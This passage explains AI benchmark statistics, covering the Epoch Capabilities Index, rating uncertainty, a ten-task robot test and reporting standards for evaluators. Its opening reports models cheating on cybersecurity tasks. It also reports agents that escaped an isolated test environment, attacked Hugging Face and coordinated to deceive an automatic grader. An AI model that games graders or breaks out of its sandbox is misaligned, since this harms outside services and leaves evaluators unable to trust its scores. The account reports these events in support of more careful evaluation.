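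The result is also weak evidence about models outside the test. Even if the five were a random sample of frontier models, the 95% Wilson interval for a five-out-of-five result would be 57% to 100%. The tasks were all about cybersecurity, where finding an unintended way in is close to the skill being tested, so a model may cheat more often there than in office work.

The finding does support checking every model's runs for cheating before comparing their scores. Suppose model A solves 60% of a benchmark honestly and cheats on 0.8% of the remaining tasks, while model B solves 50% honestly and cheats on 50.9% of the rest. If the grader counts every cheat as a success, A scores 60.3% and B scores 75.5%, even though A solved more tasks honestly.

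Agents can put great effort into deceiving a grader. In another case from July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic grader.

### How Epoch AI merges benchmarks into one number

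The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on a single scale of general capability, even if they took different tests. It combined 41 benchmarks as of June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. In its basic form, the curve is:

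predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on a single scale. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 0.2, and model X scores 50% on one benchmark while model Y scores 73%. The curve then puts Y five points above X. If Y scores 50% on a second benchmark that X was not tested on, that benchmark must be five points harder than the first. The software estimates all these values together from the available scores. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a rating, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

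According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI sets the size of a point by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and the scale has no maximum. One way to interpret a gap between scores is to compare it with the rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gap corresponds to about four months of progress.

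### Whether Claude Fable 5.2's lead is real

In November 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a record, and GPT-6 Astra at 169. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals with its ratings. Those for four earlier leading models show the typical size:

| Model | Rating | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 | 5.1 points |
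| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 | 4.7 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | 3.2 |

A 5-point gap between two ratings is significant if their errors are independent and equally large and each 90% interval is less than about 6 points wide. All four intervals are narrower than that. If the intervals for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are similar, the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

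Barry (2026) reports in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the index's new Bayesian model gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. These comparisons can account for errors that the AI models share, which a reader can't do with two separate uncertainty intervals.

These intervals reflect how precisely the available scores determine a rating, assuming the statistical model's curve is right and a single general ability is a fair summary. They don't show whether a different kind of benchmark would change the ranking.

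The intervals may also be wider for the newest models, because a benchmark separates models poorly once they score near 100%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a benchmark is a sensor*, demonstrates this with a toy model of the index. A score of 50% on a very hard set of FrontierMath problems gives a rating of 161.6, with an uncertainty of 0.75 points. A score of 95% gives a rating of 176, but the uncertainty is 4 points. The reason is the shape of the curve. If the measured score p has a small error, the resulting error in the rating is:

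error in rating = error in score / ( a × p(1 − p) )

The product p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at a score of 50% to 0.0475 at 95%, so the same small error in the score changes the rating about five times as much at 95% as at 50%. According to the post, its specific curves depend on very simplified assumptions.

The toy model's two ratings imply a slope of about 0.2. On that curve, a model rated 174 would score 93% and one rated 169 would score 82%, a difference a test could easily detect. On a benchmark 20 points easier with the same slope, they would score 99.9% and 99.6%. Claude Fable 5.2's lead therefore probably comes almost entirely from the hardest few benchmarks.

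A perfect score is also a problem because the curve never reaches 100%, so an analyst has to replace ("clip") the score with a slightly lower value. On the toy curve, clipping at 99% gives a rating of 184, while clipping at 99.9% gives 195. In the full index, other benchmarks would reduce this effect but not eliminate it. The title of a post by Tim H (2026), *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, describes the same weakness. Epoch AI publishes the code for the index, so outsiders can test how much such choices matter.

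Ratings can also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported an earlier rating of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By November, Astra's rating was 169. That 3-point change is more than half of Fable 5.2's lead, so only ratings from the same edition of the index are comparable.

The order also depends on the subject. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A company choosing a coding model at that time would have had more reason to choose Fable 5.1, despite its lower general rating. The 3-point lead would be statistically significant only if the scores' 90% intervals extended less than about 1.8 points either side, again assuming independent errors.

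Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees on its own office tasks. A record rating on the index shows that a model is ahead of others on benchmarks, but not that it is good enough for a particular job.

Epoch AI says the index is independent, though Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method and some of its researchers helped write it. The evidence supports the claim that Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the mix of benchmarks Epoch AI had collected by November 2026. It doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead. Those two roughly tied, but they could still differ by a few points, which would be equivalent to several months of progress.

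### A robot test with only ten tasks

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

If the 100 episodes were independent, the standard error would be √(0.61 × 0.39 / 100), or 4.9 points. But episodes of the same task form a cluster. A model that can't open a door will probably fail every episode of a task that requires it. In the extreme case, the model always succeeds or always fails at each task, and the 100 episodes are only as informative as ten independent ones. The standard error is then √(0.61 × 0.39 / 10), or 15.4 points.

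The table uses the design effect to show the cases in between, assuming ten episodes per task.

| Correlation within a task | Standard error | Equivalent independent episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 points | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 53 |
| 0.3 | 9.4 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 11.4 | 18 |
| 1 | 15.4 | 10 |

The total of 61 doesn't show which row applies. The model might have succeeded about six times at every task, or ten times at six tasks, once at a seventh and never at the other three. The difference matters to a buyer because the first pattern would suggest a model that is unreliable at everything, and the second one that has mastered some skills and lacks others.

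The lead needed to show that one model is better varies just as much. If episodes were independent and the two models' errors were unrelated, a gap of about 14 points would be significant. If each model either always passed or always failed a given task, an exact paired test would require the better model to pass at least six of the ten tasks that the other failed, which is a gap of 60 points.

The Wilson interval of 51% to 70% is a reasonable, and probably cautious, guide to the success rate on these ten tasks alone. The result shows that a language model can complete a substantial share of them in simulation, but it is much weaker evidence about other humanoid tasks. A simulation also can't show how well the model would handle a real robot.

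### Error bars without labels

Only 16% of the benchmark papers in a review that Arawjo cites reported any statistics, which suggests that most benchmark papers give readers no way to judge whether their results could be due to chance. The review covers research papers, not commercial leaderboards, so the share among third-party evaluators could differ.

Even when a chart includes error bars, they are hard to use without a label. Faisal, for example, gives the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 but not its confidence level. The table shows what "60% ± 3 points" could mean.

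| What the ± 3 stands for | Corresponding 95% margin |
|---|---|
| A 95% interval | ±3.0 points |
| A 90% interval | ±3.6 |
| One standard error | ±5.9 |
| The standard deviation between five runs | ±3.7, for these tasks only |

The last row uses the larger multiplier of 2.78 for five runs. It is the easiest row to misread because it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The 3.7 and the margin in the second row may measure different things, even though they look similar.

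Comparisons also need to state what their percentages measure. Faisal writes that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in 94.3% of 15 attempts. No whole number of successes out of 15 gives that percentage, since 14 would be 93.3%. The figure probably means that 94.3% of attacks succeeded at least once within 15 attempts. In that case, if every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be only about 17%, and a reader who took 94.3% as the rate for a single attempt would greatly overestimate it.

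### The minimum an evaluator should publish

Readers could check most claims themselves if comparisons reported a few details. The table lists the minimum a model comparison needs to report.

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The number of tasks, runs per task and clusters, and how the score weights them | Work out how many independent results the score rests on |
| Every model's result on every run of every task, with the task's cluster | Compare models task by task and recalculate the errors |
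| An interval for each headline gap, with its level, its method and whether it covers new tasks | Tell a real lead from a possible tie |
| The exact model version, reasoning effort, scaffold, API provider, machine and limits | Judge whether the conditions favoured one model |
| How the evaluator counted errors, refusals and runs that hit a limit | Separate failures of the model from failures of the setup |
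| The grading method, and how often a hand check of passes and failures disagreed with it | Estimate how far cheating or bad grading moved the scores |
| All models, settings and variants tried, including those left out of the results | Allow for luck in picking the best |
| Who paid, who had early access and which developers are customers | Look for conflicts of interest |

Results for individual runs are the most useful item to publish, because readers can use them to calculate the number of tasks, the gaps between models and the errors on those gaps. They also take almost no effort to publish. If Gray Swan had run just one variant of each scenario, its results for 20 models would fit in a file of 2,500 rows.

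Evaluators can publish such a file without revealing the tasks by replacing each task with a code number and each environment with a letter, as long as the codes stay the same for every model. According to Faisal, Gray Swan already publishes its data by model and environment, so readers can compare two models across the 11 environments. Separate results for each of the 25 scenarios would make that comparison more precise and show whether the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 comes from one scenario or several.
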